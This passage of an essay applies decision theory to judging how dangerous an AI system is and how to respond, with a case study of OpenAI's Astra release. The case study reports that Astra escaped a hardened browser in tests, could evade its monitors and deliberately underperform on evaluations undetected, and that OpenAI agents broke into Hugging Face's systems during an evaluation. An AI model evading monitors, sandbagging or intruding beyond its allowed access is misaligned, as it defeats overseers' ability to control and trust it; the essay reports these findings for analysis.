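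Results A and D are both three times as probable from a moderate system as from a harmless one, so that ratio doesn't distinguish them. The other ratio is 0.5 for A and 9.5 for D, and this difference is the entire reason for using safeguards after A but holding back after D.

Write $r_M$ for the moderate ratio and $r_S$ for the severe one. With only the two original responses, the loss-weighted rule from the previous section amounts to holding back when

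$$0.095\, r_M + 0.495\, r_S > 0.9.$$

If we plot $r_M$ against $r_S$, this condition is a straight line with "hold back" on one side, and every other pair of responses has its own straight line. *Indexes for Three-Class Classification Performance Assessment* (Sampat, Patel and colleagues, 2009), a review of methods for three classes, gives the general formula for these lines.

With three possible states, the posterior is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. At each corner the judge is certain of one state, and along each edge one state is impossible. A response's expected loss is the average of its losses in the three states, weighted by these probabilities, so the posteriors where two responses tie form a straight line. Segments of these lines divide the triangle into regions, one for each response that is ever the best choice. With only two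 states, the triangle becomes a line segment, and each border between regions becomes a point on it, which is the familiar cutoff.

In the running example, the borders between the pieces lie where the expected loss from releasing is 0.375 and where it is 3.5. These lines are parallel, so they divide the triangle into three bands, and the expected loss from releasing is the only number needed to tell which band a posterior is in.

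### When safeguards stop only the lesser harm

Real safeguards probably don't remove the same share of every harm. A filter that hinders a careless user may barely slow a skilled attacker. Suppose the safeguards still impose a loss of 0.3, but remove 90% of the harm from moderate systems and only 10% from severe ones.

Suppose one system has a 50% chance of being moderate, another has a 1% chance of being severe, and each is otherwise harmless. Releasing either system has an expected loss of 1, and so does holding it back. Safeguards have an expected loss of 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4 for the first system, which makes them easily the best response, but 0.3 + 0.01 × 90 = 1.2 for the second, which makes them the worst.

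So a judge who knows only the expected loss from releasing, the probability of danger, or any other single score can't always choose correctly, because the borders in the triangle are no longer parallel. All three borders meet where a system has a 12.5% chance of being moderately dangerous and a 0.75% chance of being severely dangerous. Along the edge where moderate danger is impossible, the judge should release the system until the chance of severe danger reaches 1% and then hold it back, never using safeguards. Along the edge where severe danger is impossible, the judge should add safeguards once the chance of moderate danger passes about 17% and should never hold the system back.

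With this change, safeguards are still best after A, but after B their expected loss would be 1.39, so the judge again holds those systems back.

A one-dimensional danger score is enough for choosing a response when the loss from every response is a fixed amount plus a fixed fraction of the loss from releasing the system. Someone defending such a score could reasonably argue that their safeguards come close enough to meeting this condition, but they would have to test that claim on the most dangerous systems, where evidence is hardest to get.

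### Withholding judgment

A judge can also decline to give a verdict. Engineers studied this option early for machines that recognize patterns. For example, a machine that can't tell which of two letters it sees can pass the image to a person. The standard treatment, Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), describes the best rule for rejecting a case and how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more cases.

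In the simplest version, a correct verdict has no loss, any wrong verdict has a loss of 1, and withholding a verdict has a loss of $c$. The chance that the most probable class is wrong is 1 minus its posterior probability, so the judge should withhold when that posterior probability is $1 - c$ or less. If $c$ is 0.2 and there are two classes, the judge says "dangerous" when the probability of danger is above 80%, says "safe" when it is below 20%, and withholds otherwise. With two classes, the more probable one always has a probability of at least 50%, so withholding is useful only if $c$ is below 0.5.

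Letting the judge withhold a verdict changes the two-way model only slightly. In *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020) proved that the judge needs to answer only two yes-or-no questions: whether the probability of danger is above $c$, and whether it is above $1 - c$. With more classes, there is one question for each class, which is whether its probability is above $1 - c$. When $c$ is below 0.5, at most one answer can be yes, and if every answer is no, the judge withholds. If $c$ is 0.2, for example, the judge has to know only whether a probability is above 80%, not whether it is 88% or 96%. Charoenphakdee and colleagues wanted to avoid estimating exact probabilities because neural networks are often bad at it.

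Misses and false alarms rarely have equal costs, however. Hu (2011), in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, gives the condition for the general case with two classes. If correct verdicts have no loss and the two kinds of error have losses $m$ and $f$, withholding is worth considering only if it costs less than

$$\frac{m f}{m + f}.$$

In the two-way version of the running example, $m$ is 5.9 and $f$ is 1, both measured from the best response in each state. The limit is therefore 5.9/6.9, or about 0.86. If the loss from withholding is 0.3, the judge should withhold whenever the probability of danger is between 5% and 70%. That range includes the base rate of 10%, so a judge with no evidence would withhold.

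When harms are graded, comparing $c$ with an expected loss makes more sense than comparing it with a probability of error. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) states Chow's rule in this form, which is to withhold a prediction when the best one available has an expected loss of at least $c$.

The cost of withholding, $c$, is hard to determine. Hu points out that it is generally unknown, even when the application supplies the costs of errors. In pattern recognition, $c$ might be the wage of the person who reads the unclear letters. For an AI developer, withholding usually means delaying a release and testing further, so its cost depends on how good the next test is. In the running example, with only release and holding back available, the original test lowers the expected loss from 0.69 per system to 0.595. Waiting for its result is therefore worthwhile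 if the test and the delay together cost less than 0.095. With the 80% safeguards also available, the limit is 0.071. A fixed $c$ leaves out this calculation, as well as who bears the risk if people inside the company keep using the system during the delay.

Hu's survey of earlier work also separates two reasons for withholding a verdict that a plain "undecided" would not distinguish. The evidence may fall between two classes, or the case may be unlike anything in any class. A judge can also give a partial verdict, which names a set of possible classes and rules out the others. For example, a system might be judged moderate or severe, but not harmless. It would be useful to know which of these an evaluator of a new AI system means, because more of the same testing may resolve a borderline case but may not help much with a system that is unlike all earlier ones.

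### ROC analysis with three classes

In the two-way model, an ROC curve describes how good a test is without reference to losses or base rates. This is much harder with three classes.

A judge can be wrong in two ways about each of three states, which gives six error rates. With $N$ states there are $N^2 - N$ error rates and as many error costs, so five levels of danger would mean 20 of each. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) mentions this quadratic growth in the number of costs as an obstacle to extending cost-based methods beyond two classes.

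With $N$ classes, the ROC curve becomes a surface with $N^2 - N - 1$ dimensions in a space with $N^2 - N$. For two classes, this is the usual curve in a plane. For three, it is a five-dimensional surface in six-dimensional space, which is impossible to draw. A table of losses for three states and three responses also has five degrees of freedom. It has nine entries, but adding a constant to all the losses in one state doesn't change which response is best, which removes one degree of freedom for each of the three states. Changing the unit of loss doesn't change the best response either, which removes one more.

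Edwards, Metz and Kupinski proved that with more than two classes, as with two, a judge who uses the likelihood ratios in the best way gets an ROC surface that no other judge can beat. But there is no convenient summary of that surface. *Three-Class ROC Analysis* (He, Gallas and Frey, 2010) describes ROC analysis for several classes as a theoretical problem that has been open since the 1950s.

Their own solution is to assume that, for any given true state, all wrong verdicts are equally bad. This reduces the five-dimensional surface to a two-dimensional one, with the share of correct verdicts in each of the three classes as its axes. He, Links and colleagues (2005) call the method practical, though not fully general, in an earlier abstract, *Three-Class ROC Analysis*. They developed it to tell apart normal heart tissue, tissue with a reduced blood supply and dead tissue.

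He and colleagues' assumption is a poor fit for judging danger. Suppose the judge releases systems called harmless, puts safeguards on those called moderate and holds back those called severe. With the 80% safeguards, calling a severe system moderate has a loss of 20.3, while calling it harmless has a loss of 100. The assumption would give both mistakes the same loss.

Sampat and colleagues describe a different simplification, designed for breast scans, in which a case may be malignant, benign or normal. They assume that confusing benign with normal does no harm, and that calling a malignant case either benign or normal is the worst possible error. Only one border then remains, between malignant and everything else. When two of the three verdicts have the same consequences, the problem reduces to two verdicts, although the judge still needs both likelihood ratios to place the border.

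People have also looked for a replacement for the area under the curve. The obvious candidate is the volume under the surface, but the result depends on which surface is used. In *The hypervolume under the ROC hypersurface of "Near-Guessing" and "Near-Perfect" observers*, Edwards, Metz and Nishikawa (2005) used the full space of error rates and found that the volume is zero both for a judge who guesses and for one who is always right. A guesser can only choose how often to give each verdict. With three classes, this allows two degrees of freedom instead of five, so the surface has too few dimensions to have any volume beneath it.

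The volume works better if the axes are the shares of correct verdicts. In *Optimal Allocation and Volume Under Surface*, Feng, Hong and colleagues (2026) give it an interpretation that doesn't require the classes to have an order, and they say earlier work lacked one. The volume is the chance that the best possible judge, given one case from each class in random order, labels them all correctly. For three classes, it is 1/6 for guessing and 1 for a perfect test. The test with results A, B and C has a volume of 0.51, about three times that of guessing.

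But the volume doesn't measure how useful a test is to a judge. Three tests could each perfectly separate one kind of system from the other two but be unable to distinguish those two from each other. Each test would have a volume of 0.5, because the judge would label one system correctly and have an even chance of labeling the other two correctly. The table gives the total loss over 10,000 systems if the judge responds as well as possible, with the 80% safeguards available.

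| Kinds the test can't tell apart | Volume | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate and severe | 0.5 | 1,000 |
| Harmless and moderate | 0.5 | 1,950 |
| Harmless and severe | 0.5 | 4,380 |

The last test is worthless, since putting safeguards on everything without a test also has a loss of 4,380. Sampat and colleagues found the same problem in simulations. They made the first two classes overlap completely, then the last two instead, and several of the indexes they compared gave similar values both times. Indexes that kept the pairs of classes separate gave different values.

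Research on a better summary continues. *A Multiclass ROC Curve* (2025) proposes a system of weights that combines several two-class curves into one.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

In August and September 2026, OpenAI had to make a decision of this kind about Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the Preparedness Framework, has separate capability thresholds called High and Critical. The company had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High for cybersecurity.

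A model reaches the Critical threshold if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them. It also reaches the threshold if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

On the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from a few days of internal tests and from expert assessments that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It announced this the next day. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent, including during training and evaluation. It also planned for government agencies and outside safety organizations to test the model.

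On September 1, OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to meet the threshold. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new set of 20 newer ones, and while working on these Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser and took control of the computer running it. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

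OpenAI had also paused some frontier training for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Astra was not involved in the break-in, but the pause covered part of its training. OpenAI held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a major one on August 28.

Two days after the Critical verdict, OpenAI released the model. It planned to offer the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. Accounts that OpenAI considered higher-risk got a version that refused more kinds of requests. Automatic monitors could stop a task in progress.

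| Date | Verdict on Astra | Main responses |
|---|---|---|
| August 7 | Critical level not ruled out | Pause work that lacks stricter controls, monitor the rest, test further |
| September 1 | Critical | Delay release while finishing safeguards, plan limited access |
| September 3 | Critical, with safeguards that OpenAI considers sufficient | Release, with limits that depend on the user |

"Cannot rule out" is a partial verdict of the kind Hu describes. OpenAI had not decided between High and Critical, but it started applying stricter controls. It required less evidence for those controls than for calling the model Critical, so in effect it had two evidence cutoffs.

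OpenAI restricted Astra when it was unsure whether the system was dangerous, and released it once it was sure that it was, because the safeguards had improved in the meantime and changed the table of losses. This sequence would look backwards if "dangerous" meant "hold back". The same thing can happen in the running example. After result D, the judge should hold a system back if safeguards remove 80% of the loss. If better safeguards remove more than about 84% at the same cost, the judge should release the system with them, even though the evidence of danger is as strong as before.

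The calculation therefore depends on how much of the severe harm the safeguards prevent. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get around its refusals, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but a refusal rate doesn't measure the share of harm prevented, because a determined attacker can try again. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the release, also reported that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when testers asked it to, and could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. OpenAI says that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks security restrictions less often than its predecessor. The findings still matter, because in the calculation a 1% chance of severe danger was a reason to hold back if the safeguards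 failed mainly in the worst cases.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported that OpenAI acknowledged the safeguards would also stop some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own weaknesses. In the running example, this lost work is part of the 0.3.

### When yes or no is enough

There is still a good argument for keeping the two-way model. If crossing a threshold triggers one fixed response, the judge needs only a yes or a no. The two conditions in OpenAI's Critical threshold describe different abilities, but meeting either one triggers the same requirement for stronger safeguards. OpenAI then had to decide whether the safeguards were good enough for release, which is also a yes-or-no question. A company can commit to yes-or-no rules like these before it knows the test results, and outsiders can check whether it kept its word.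 A table with many states and responses gives the company more room to adjust the numbers until they favor the response it wanted.

The invented numbers also support this. A perfect test for any kind of danger that gives no information about severity results in a total loss of 1,000. Knowing the exact state of every system would reduce the loss only to 715. If tests were that good, a simple gate would provide nearly all the benefit.

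A developer can also always choose among several responses by comparing them two at a time, and each comparison is a two-way test of the kind described in the previous section. However, the boundary between safe and dangerous can move between comparisons. With the 80% safeguards, a moderate system has a loss of 2 if released without safeguards, 0.7 if released with them and 1 if held back. It therefore counts as dangerous when the choice is between plain release and safeguards, because the stricter response is better, but as safe when the choice is between safeguards and holding back, because the less strict response is better. A developer who uses both tests needs a separate definition of "dangerous" for each.

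## Danger as a matter of degree

Splitting the dangerous systems into moderate and severe ones changed which systems the judge should hold back, and the same arithmetic works with more categories. Real systems could cause any amount of harm, and a developer can make safeguards slightly stricter or looser, so both the danger and the response may be matters of degree.

Let the state $\theta$ be a number, such as the loss that releasing the system would cause. The posterior is then a density $p(\theta \mid e)$, and the sum in the general rule becomes an integral:

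$$\text{choose the } a \text{ that minimizes } \int p(\theta \mid e)\, L(a, \theta)\, d\theta.$$

To see why no other rule does better, consider a policy $a(e)$ that fixes a response to every possible test result in advance. Its average loss over all systems and all results is

$$\int p(e) \left[ \int p(\theta \mid e)\, L(a(e), \theta)\, d\theta \right] de.$$

Each bracketed term depends only on the response to one result, and $p(e)$ is never negative, so a judge who minimizes each bracketed term also minimizes the total.

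Suppose the judge can only release a system or hold it back, and holding back has a loss of 1. Then this is Jeffrey's rule with an integral in place of the sum, and the judge should hold a system back when the posterior mean of $\theta$ is above 1. If the test also has monotone likelihood ratios, the rule is again a single cutoff on the score.

### When safeguards are adjustable

The safeguards in the invented example removed 80% of the harm at a cost of 0.3. Suppose the developer can now choose any strictness, and each halving of the remaining harm costs about another 0.13, so that removing 80% still costs 0.3. Let $q$ be the share of the harm that remains and $x$ the expected loss from releasing the system without safeguards. The expected loss is then

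$$qx + 0.186 \ln \frac{1}{q},$$

which is smallest when $q = 0.186/x$. In other words, the judge should tighten the safeguards until the expected remaining harm is 0.186. If $x$ is below that to begin with, the system needs no safeguards.

| Result | Expected loss from plain release | Harm to remove | Expected loss with those safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 73% | 0.43 |
| B | 1.25 | 85% | 0.54 |
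| C | 0.15 | None | 0.15 |
| D | 4.3 | 96% | 0.77 |

The judge previously held systems back after result D, but very strict safeguards are now a better choice unless $x$ is above about 15.

The judge now has to estimate $x$, because the right strictness depends on how large it is. Moderate errors in the estimate add little to the loss. An estimate that is twice the true value makes the safeguards too strict and adds about 0.04, while one that is half the true value adds about 0.06. When the judge can only release the system or hold it back, the same error can add much more. A judge who estimates 0.95 when the true value is 1.9 will release the system and lose 0.9 more than necessary.

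Which number the judge should estimate depends on the losses. Here it is the average harm. Suppose instead that every level of danger has its own correct strictness, and that each unit of strictness below the correct level costs 5.9 while each unit above it costs 1. Raising the strictness $a$ by a small step is worthwhile as long as

$$5.9\, P(\theta > a \mid e) > P(\theta < a \mid e).$$

The judge should stop when the probability that the danger exceeds $a$ has fallen to 1/6.9, or 14.5%. This is the same break-even probability as in the two-way model, because each small step is a two-way decision with its danger boundary at $a$. If being too strict and too lax were equally bad, the judge would stop at the median.

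### Rare extremes

An average can depend mostly on outcomes that almost never happen. Suppose that each time the harm from a disaster rises tenfold, its probability falls to a fifth. Each step up the scale then contributes twice as much to the expected loss as the step below it. The table applies this pattern to invented disasters that kill between 100 and a million people.

| Deaths | Share of disasters | Share of expected deaths |
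|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 13% |
| 100,000 | 0.64% | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.13% | 52% |

Four disasters in five kill 100 people, but the average death toll is about 2,480. A class such as "more than 50 deaths" includes all five rows. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that a California law on advanced AI uses this 50-death threshold. If we know only that a system might cause a disaster in this class, we know very little about how much harm to expect.

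The average also depends heavily on assumptions about the largest disasters. Adding a row for 10 million deaths would roughly double it. If each tenfold rise in harm made a disaster 20 times less likely instead of five, the average would be only about 184, and small disasters would account for most of it. If that factor were ten, every row would contribute equally, and below ten the largest disasters would contribute the most. Records of small disasters could help estimate the factor for small disasters, but the average depends on whether the same factor holds for the largest ones, for which there may be no records.

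### The cost of using two classes anyway

Bismut and Straub calculate what an inspector loses by sorting a continuous state into two classes. They use the same worked example as before, in which the best policy is to repair whenever the signal exceeds 0.016. Most flaws are small, with an average size of 0.03 on an arbitrary scale. Larger flaws tend to give stronger signals, but noise often makes a signal two or three times too strong or too weak.

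A repair costs 1 and a failure costs 800. Without repairs, the average chance of failure is 0.12%, and the chance rises steeply with the size of the flaw. A repair lowers the chance of failure to 0.01%. The expected cost is 1.08 if everything is repaired and 0.94 if nothing is, so without an inspection, doing nothing is best.

The cutoff of 0.016, which accounts for the full range of flaw sizes, lowers the expected cost to 0.65. If the inspector's model has only two classes of flaw, above and below a size of 0.1, the expected cost under that model is 0.76. With the boundary at 0.2, it is 0.91, and the inspection seems almost useless.

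These figures make the two-class models look worse than they are. A boundary at 0.1 moves the cutoff only to 0.017. Bismut and Straub plot the expected cost of every cutoff using the full range of flaw sizes. The cost is lowest at a cutoff of 0.016, where it is 0.65, and rises only to 0.70 at 0.03, so at 0.017 it must still be about 0.65. Nearly all of the difference between 0.65 and 0.76 therefore comes from the two-class model's mistaken estimate of what its decisions cost, though Bismut and Straub treat it as a loss from less efficient decisions.

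The two-class model mistakenly treats every flaw in a class as equally likely to cause a failure. The inspection is more likely to catch the larger flaws in each class, which are also the more dangerous ones. The flaws it misses are therefore safer on average than the class as a whole, so the model overestimates the damage they will do.

Bismut and Straub don't give a cutoff for the boundary at 0.2, but their formulas give one of about 0.043, with an actual cost of about 0.75. Part of the loss here is real, because only about 0.13% of flaws are larger than 0.2, so the model groups many fairly dangerous flaws with harmless ones.

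| Model of flaw size | Repair above | Cost according to the model | Actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No inspection | – | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Continuous | 0.016 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Two classes, boundary at 0.1 | 0.017 | 0.76 | About 0.65 |
| Two classes, boundary at 0.2 | 0.043 | 0.91 | About 0.75 |

Even with the boundary at 0.1, the mistaken estimate could affect the decision whether to inspect. The inspection saves about 0.29, but the estimate from the two-class model is 0.18. If the inspection cost 0.2, an engineer who trusted that model would wrongly cancel it.

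Calibrating on an unrepresentative batch of flaws can increase the loss more than using two classes does. The batch described earlier moved the cutoff to 0.040, where the actual loss is about 0.74.

An inspector can also reduce the signal to two values. In this example, that loses no useful information if the cutoff is 0.016, because a single repair decision depends only on which side of the cutoff the signal falls. It can lose useful information when more evidence will arrive later. Bismut and Straub give a second example, in which an engineer checks concrete twice for corroded steel and can repair it after either check. The best plan without any checks costs €7.5 million on average. Using the exact voltage from both checks lowers this to €3.7 million, because a borderline first reading changes how much evidence the engineer needs from the second. If the engineer uses only whether each reading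 passes a fixed cutoff, the cost is €3.8 million with the best cutoff and €4.2 million with one from an earlier paper. With a poorly chosen cutoff and automatic repairs, it reaches €8 million, more than the best plan without checks.

### How much information two classes keep

Reducing a measurement to two classes also makes it harder to learn what the measurement predicts. Suppose a measurement has a normal distribution, and a researcher replaces each value with +1 if it is above the median and −1 if it is below. The correlation between the original values and the new ones is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80. An outcome that depends linearly on the original measurement therefore correlates only 0.80 times as strongly with the two-class version. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the information that remains, $2/\pi$ or about 64%, so for a weak relationship the researcher would need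 about 157 cases in two classes to learn as much as from 100 exact measurements.

A split at the median is the best case for two classes. If the upper class contains a share $p$ of the cases, the remaining information is

$$\frac{\varphi(c)^2}{p(1-p)},$$

where $c$ is the cutoff in standard deviations from the mean and $\varphi$ is the normal density. Separating the top 10% from the rest keeps 34% of the information, and separating the top 1% keeps only 7%. Rare classes such as "severely dangerous" are therefore especially wasteful as a substitute for measurements. Adding a third class helps a lot. With 27% of cases in each outer class and the rest in the middle, three classes keep 81%.

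Beltran and Tarwater (2024), in *Overcoming the pitfalls of categorizing continuous variables in ecology, evolution and behaviour*, use simulated penguin data to show that sorting a continuous variable into classes reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. They reviewed 72 recent papers and found that 31% used classes for a variable that could have stayed continuous. In one of their examples, a researcher calls a 42 mm lizard "medium" and a 41 mm one "small", although the measurements could be off by 3 mm. They point out that a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to list a species as endangered, doesn't require yes-or-no measurements.

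Researchers who use classes should explain how they chose the boundaries. Altman, McShane and colleagues (2012), in *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, ask for this in cancer research. Beltran and Tarwater found that ecologists rarely justified their choices.

The 64% figure applies to linear relationships. If harm jumps sharply at some level of ability, dividing systems into two classes at that level may lose no information. Losing information also doesn't always lead to worse decisions, as in the flaw inspection with a boundary at 0.1.

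### Fuzzy signal detection theory

Parasuraman and colleagues keep the four outcomes of signal detection theory but let each one happen to a degree. In their fuzzy version, every event has a number $s$ between 0 and 1 for how much of a signal it is, and every response has a number $r$ for how strongly the judge says yes. In air traffic control, they give a collision $s = 1$, two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart $s = 0.9$, and two aircraft 10 miles apart $s = 0.5$. The four outcomes are

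$$\begin{aligned}
\text{hit} &= \min(s, r), \\
\text{miss} &= \max(s - r, 0), \\
\text{false alarm} &= \max(r - s, 0), \\
\text{correct rejection} &= \min(1 - s, 1 - r).
\end{aligned}$$

The values for hit, miss, false alarm and correct rejection always add up to 1. When the degree of danger $s$ and the response strength $r$ are each either 0 or 1, the values reduce to the usual four outcomes. If a judge notices the danger but responds too weakly, giving a response of strength 0.5 to a system that is dangerous to degree 0.8, the hit is 0.5, the miss is 0.3, the false alarm is 0 and the correct rejection is 0.2.

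The fuzzy hit rate is the sum of the hits divided by the sum of $s$, and the fuzzy false-alarm rate is the sum of the false alarms divided by the sum of $1 - s$. Suppose the judge also gives a response of 0.5 to a second system with $s = 0.2$. This adds a hit of 0.2 and a false alarm of 0.3, so the hit rate over the two systems is 0.7 and the false-alarm rate is 0.3.

Szalma and Hancock (2013), in *A Signal Improvement to Signal Detection Analysis*, tested whether researchers can use these fuzzy rates in the standard formula for sensitivity, which measures how well a judge tells signals from noise. The formula converts both rates to positions on a normal curve and subtracts one from the other. It makes sense for fuzzy rates only if they follow the same statistical pattern as ordinary ones.

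Six students watched a gray square appear on a screen for one of seven durations and rated each duration from 1 to 7. The durations differed by 20 milliseconds in the harder version and 80 in the easier one. Szalma and Hancock scored the same answers with both the standard and fuzzy methods. For standard scoring, they had to count the middle duration as either a signal or a nonsignal, and this choice sometimes determined whether the answers fitted the expected pattern. They concluded that the fuzzy rates follow the pattern, although one student's answers in the easier version didn't fit it under either method.

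Fuzzy scoring usually gave higher sensitivity than standard scoring. In the harder version, it raised one student's score from about 0.37 to 1.11. Szalma and Hancock see this as an advantage because standard scoring can treat a near miss as a complete error. But the student's answers were the same under both methods, so the higher score reflects partial credit for close answers, not a better ability to tell durations apart.

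The formulas can even give a good score to a judge who ignores the evidence. In the example with two systems, the judge gave both the same response, yet the hit rate was much higher than the false-alarm rate. If a student in the experiment had pressed the middle key every time without looking, the fuzzy hit rate would have been 71% and the false-alarm rate 29%. The standard formula then gives a sensitivity of 1.13, about the same as the student's actual score, when it should be zero. Parasuraman and colleagues also suggest using the correlation between $s$ and $r$, which would avoid this problem because a constant response doesn't correlate with anything.

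Another objection is that a degree of danger is neither a probability nor a loss, and the judge needs both to choose a response. Suppose harmless systems have $s = 0$, moderate ones 0.5 and severe ones 1. A system that is certainly moderate has a degree of 0.5, and a system that is equally likely to be harmless or severe has the same degree on average. But the expected loss is 2 from releasing the first and 50 from releasing the second. If the only available safeguards remove 80% of the harm, the judge should use them on the first system and hold the second one back.

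Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish degrees of membership from subjective probabilities, but they allow $r$ to represent probability, confidence or severity. They warn against mismatched scales. For example, a response of 0.9 that means "90% sure" isn't comparable to a signal of 0.9 that means "almost as bad as possible". They also admit that the numbers assigned to $s$ can be somewhat arbitrary, but reply that the sharp boundaries in the standard theory often are too. This is fair, but it doesn't supply the missing probabilities and losses. A judge could make $s$ proportional to loss, so that severe systems have $s = 1$ and moderate ones have $s = 0.02$. Then $s$ would be the continuous state on another scale, and the judge could minimize expected loss without the fuzzy formulas.

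### Estimating harm from AI cyberattacks

Applying the continuous rule to AI requires an estimate of how much harm a system would do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, attempt this for cyberattacks carried out with AI. They object to relying on capability thresholds alone because a company that doesn't measure risk can't tell how much its safeguards reduce it.

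They model nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable governments. The expected yearly loss from each, in dollars, is the product of four factors:

- the number of attackers
- the number of attempts each attacker makes in a year
- the chance that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from a successful attack

Because the factors are multiplied, modest changes in each can produce a large change in the expected loss. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the expected loss would be about five times as high. The chance of success is also a product, because an attack has several necessary steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it.

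The researchers first estimated each factor without useful AI, mostly from records of past attacks. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had AI that could solve particular tasks from two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 puzzles like those in hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programs that pay people to find them. Experts gave a best guess and a plausible range for each factor, and a computer repeatedly drew values from these estimates to produce a distribution of total losses. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), describes the general procedure.

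This takes a lot of work. One model required about 50 estimates from each expert, so the nine human experts worked only on ransomware attacks against small businesses. For the other kinds of attack, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert looked for implausible answers.

The best AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss in seven of the nine risk models, with the largest relative increase for amateur phishing. AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks raised losses further. No single factor explained the increase across all nine models.

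The expected loss fell for government espionage and for ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' explanation was that AI tools might hinder the attackers, but Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The simulated experts' ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the original estimates, which removed some of the rare, very large losses and lowered the average. These two results are therefore weak evidence that AI would make such attacks less harmful.

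For ransomware against small businesses, the human and simulated experts' probability estimates differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The humans expected a much larger increase in losses, in some cases more than ten times larger. Their average loss was higher than three-quarters of the values in their distribution, so a minority of very bad outcomes had a large effect on it.

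Murray and colleagues list these extreme outcomes among the weaknesses of their method. Experts find it hard to estimate intuitively how likely or how large a catastrophe would be, and the researchers think a separate model of the extremes would be more accurate. The method also treats each step of an attack as a complete success or failure, although a real attacker may steal only some of the data or leave clues. It assumes that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities despite any safeguards, and leaves out improvements in defense. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, which also predate much more capable systems such as Astra.

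Jackson and colleagues raise two further problems with such models. Benchmarks are better at showing that an ability exists than at showing how often people will use it or how much harm they will do. Most models also assume that their factors are independent, which is rarely justified. Suppose each of four factors is equally likely to be 1 or 3. Their product averages 16 if they are independent, but 41 if they are always high or low together. Murray and colleagues deal with part of this problem by drawing all the factors from one expert at a time, so that an expert's general pessimism is reflected in every factor.

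Even with better estimates of harm, the judge couldn't choose a response without also knowing what people would lose if the developer held the system back or added safeguards. These models don't estimate that loss.

Jackson and colleagues describe another approach, which estimates the probability that harm will exceed a threshold. Murray and colleagues agree that decision-makers may prefer this to an expected loss. But one threshold hides everything above it. In the table of disasters, the chance of more than 50 deaths would be the same if every disaster killed a million people. Estimating the probability for many thresholds would solve this, because for any harm $H$ that can't be negative, the expected harm is the area under the resulting curve:

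$$E[H] = \int_0^\infty P(H > h)\, dh.$$

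## Several kinds of danger at once

So far danger has been a single number, which can't describe a system that is excellent at breaking into computers but knows little biology. The state can instead be a list of numbers, which could include the system's abilities in biology, cyberattack and AI research, along with its *propensities*. A propensity is how often a system does a harmful thing when it has the chance, as distinct from whether it can.

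When systems are scored on two kinds of danger, each system is a point on a plane, and "dangerous" is a region of that plane. The danger boundary is then the edge of the region instead of a point on a scale, so someone has to choose its shape as well as its position.

### Three shapes for the dangerous region

The simplest choice is to set a separate threshold for each number and call a system dangerous if any number exceeds its threshold. OpenAI's policy does this even within cybersecurity, where either of two abilities is enough for the Critical level. Another choice is to compare a weighted sum of the numbers with a single threshold. A third is to multiply the numbers together, which makes most sense when they measure an ability and a propensity.

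Suppose each released system gets one chance to do harm. Its ability is the loss it would cause by taking that chance, and its propensity is the probability that it takes it. The expected loss from releasing the system is ability times propensity. Holding it back has a loss of 1, so under the product rule a system counts as dangerous when the product is above 1. The any-one rule in the table has lines at an ability of 50 and a propensity of 50%. Under the weighted sum, each number is divided by its line, and a system counts as dangerous if the two results add up to more than 1.

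| System | Ability | Propensity | Any one | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able but well behaved | 100 | 0.1% | Dangerous | Dangerous | Safe (0.1) |
| Moderate in both | 20 | 10% | Safe | Safe | Dangerous (2) |
| Fairly high in both | 40 | 30% | Safe | Dangerous | Dangerous (12) |
| Badly behaved but weak | 0.5 | 90% | Dangerous | Dangerous | Safe (0.45) |

The product classifies all four systems correctly because the example was built that way. The any-one rule gets all four wrong, and the weighted sum gets three wrong. Changing the thresholds or weights couldn't completely fix either rule, because the two systems that are extreme in one respect are safe, while the one that is moderate in both is dangerous.

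The weighted sum is appropriate when harms add up, as when a system could cause some damage through biology and some through cyberattacks. The any-one rule can approximate the sum if the harms differ greatly in size. If the expected losses in three domains are 0.01, 0.1 and 5, the total is 5.11, and considering only the largest would lead to the same decision. The approximation is less accurate when several domains have similar expected losses.

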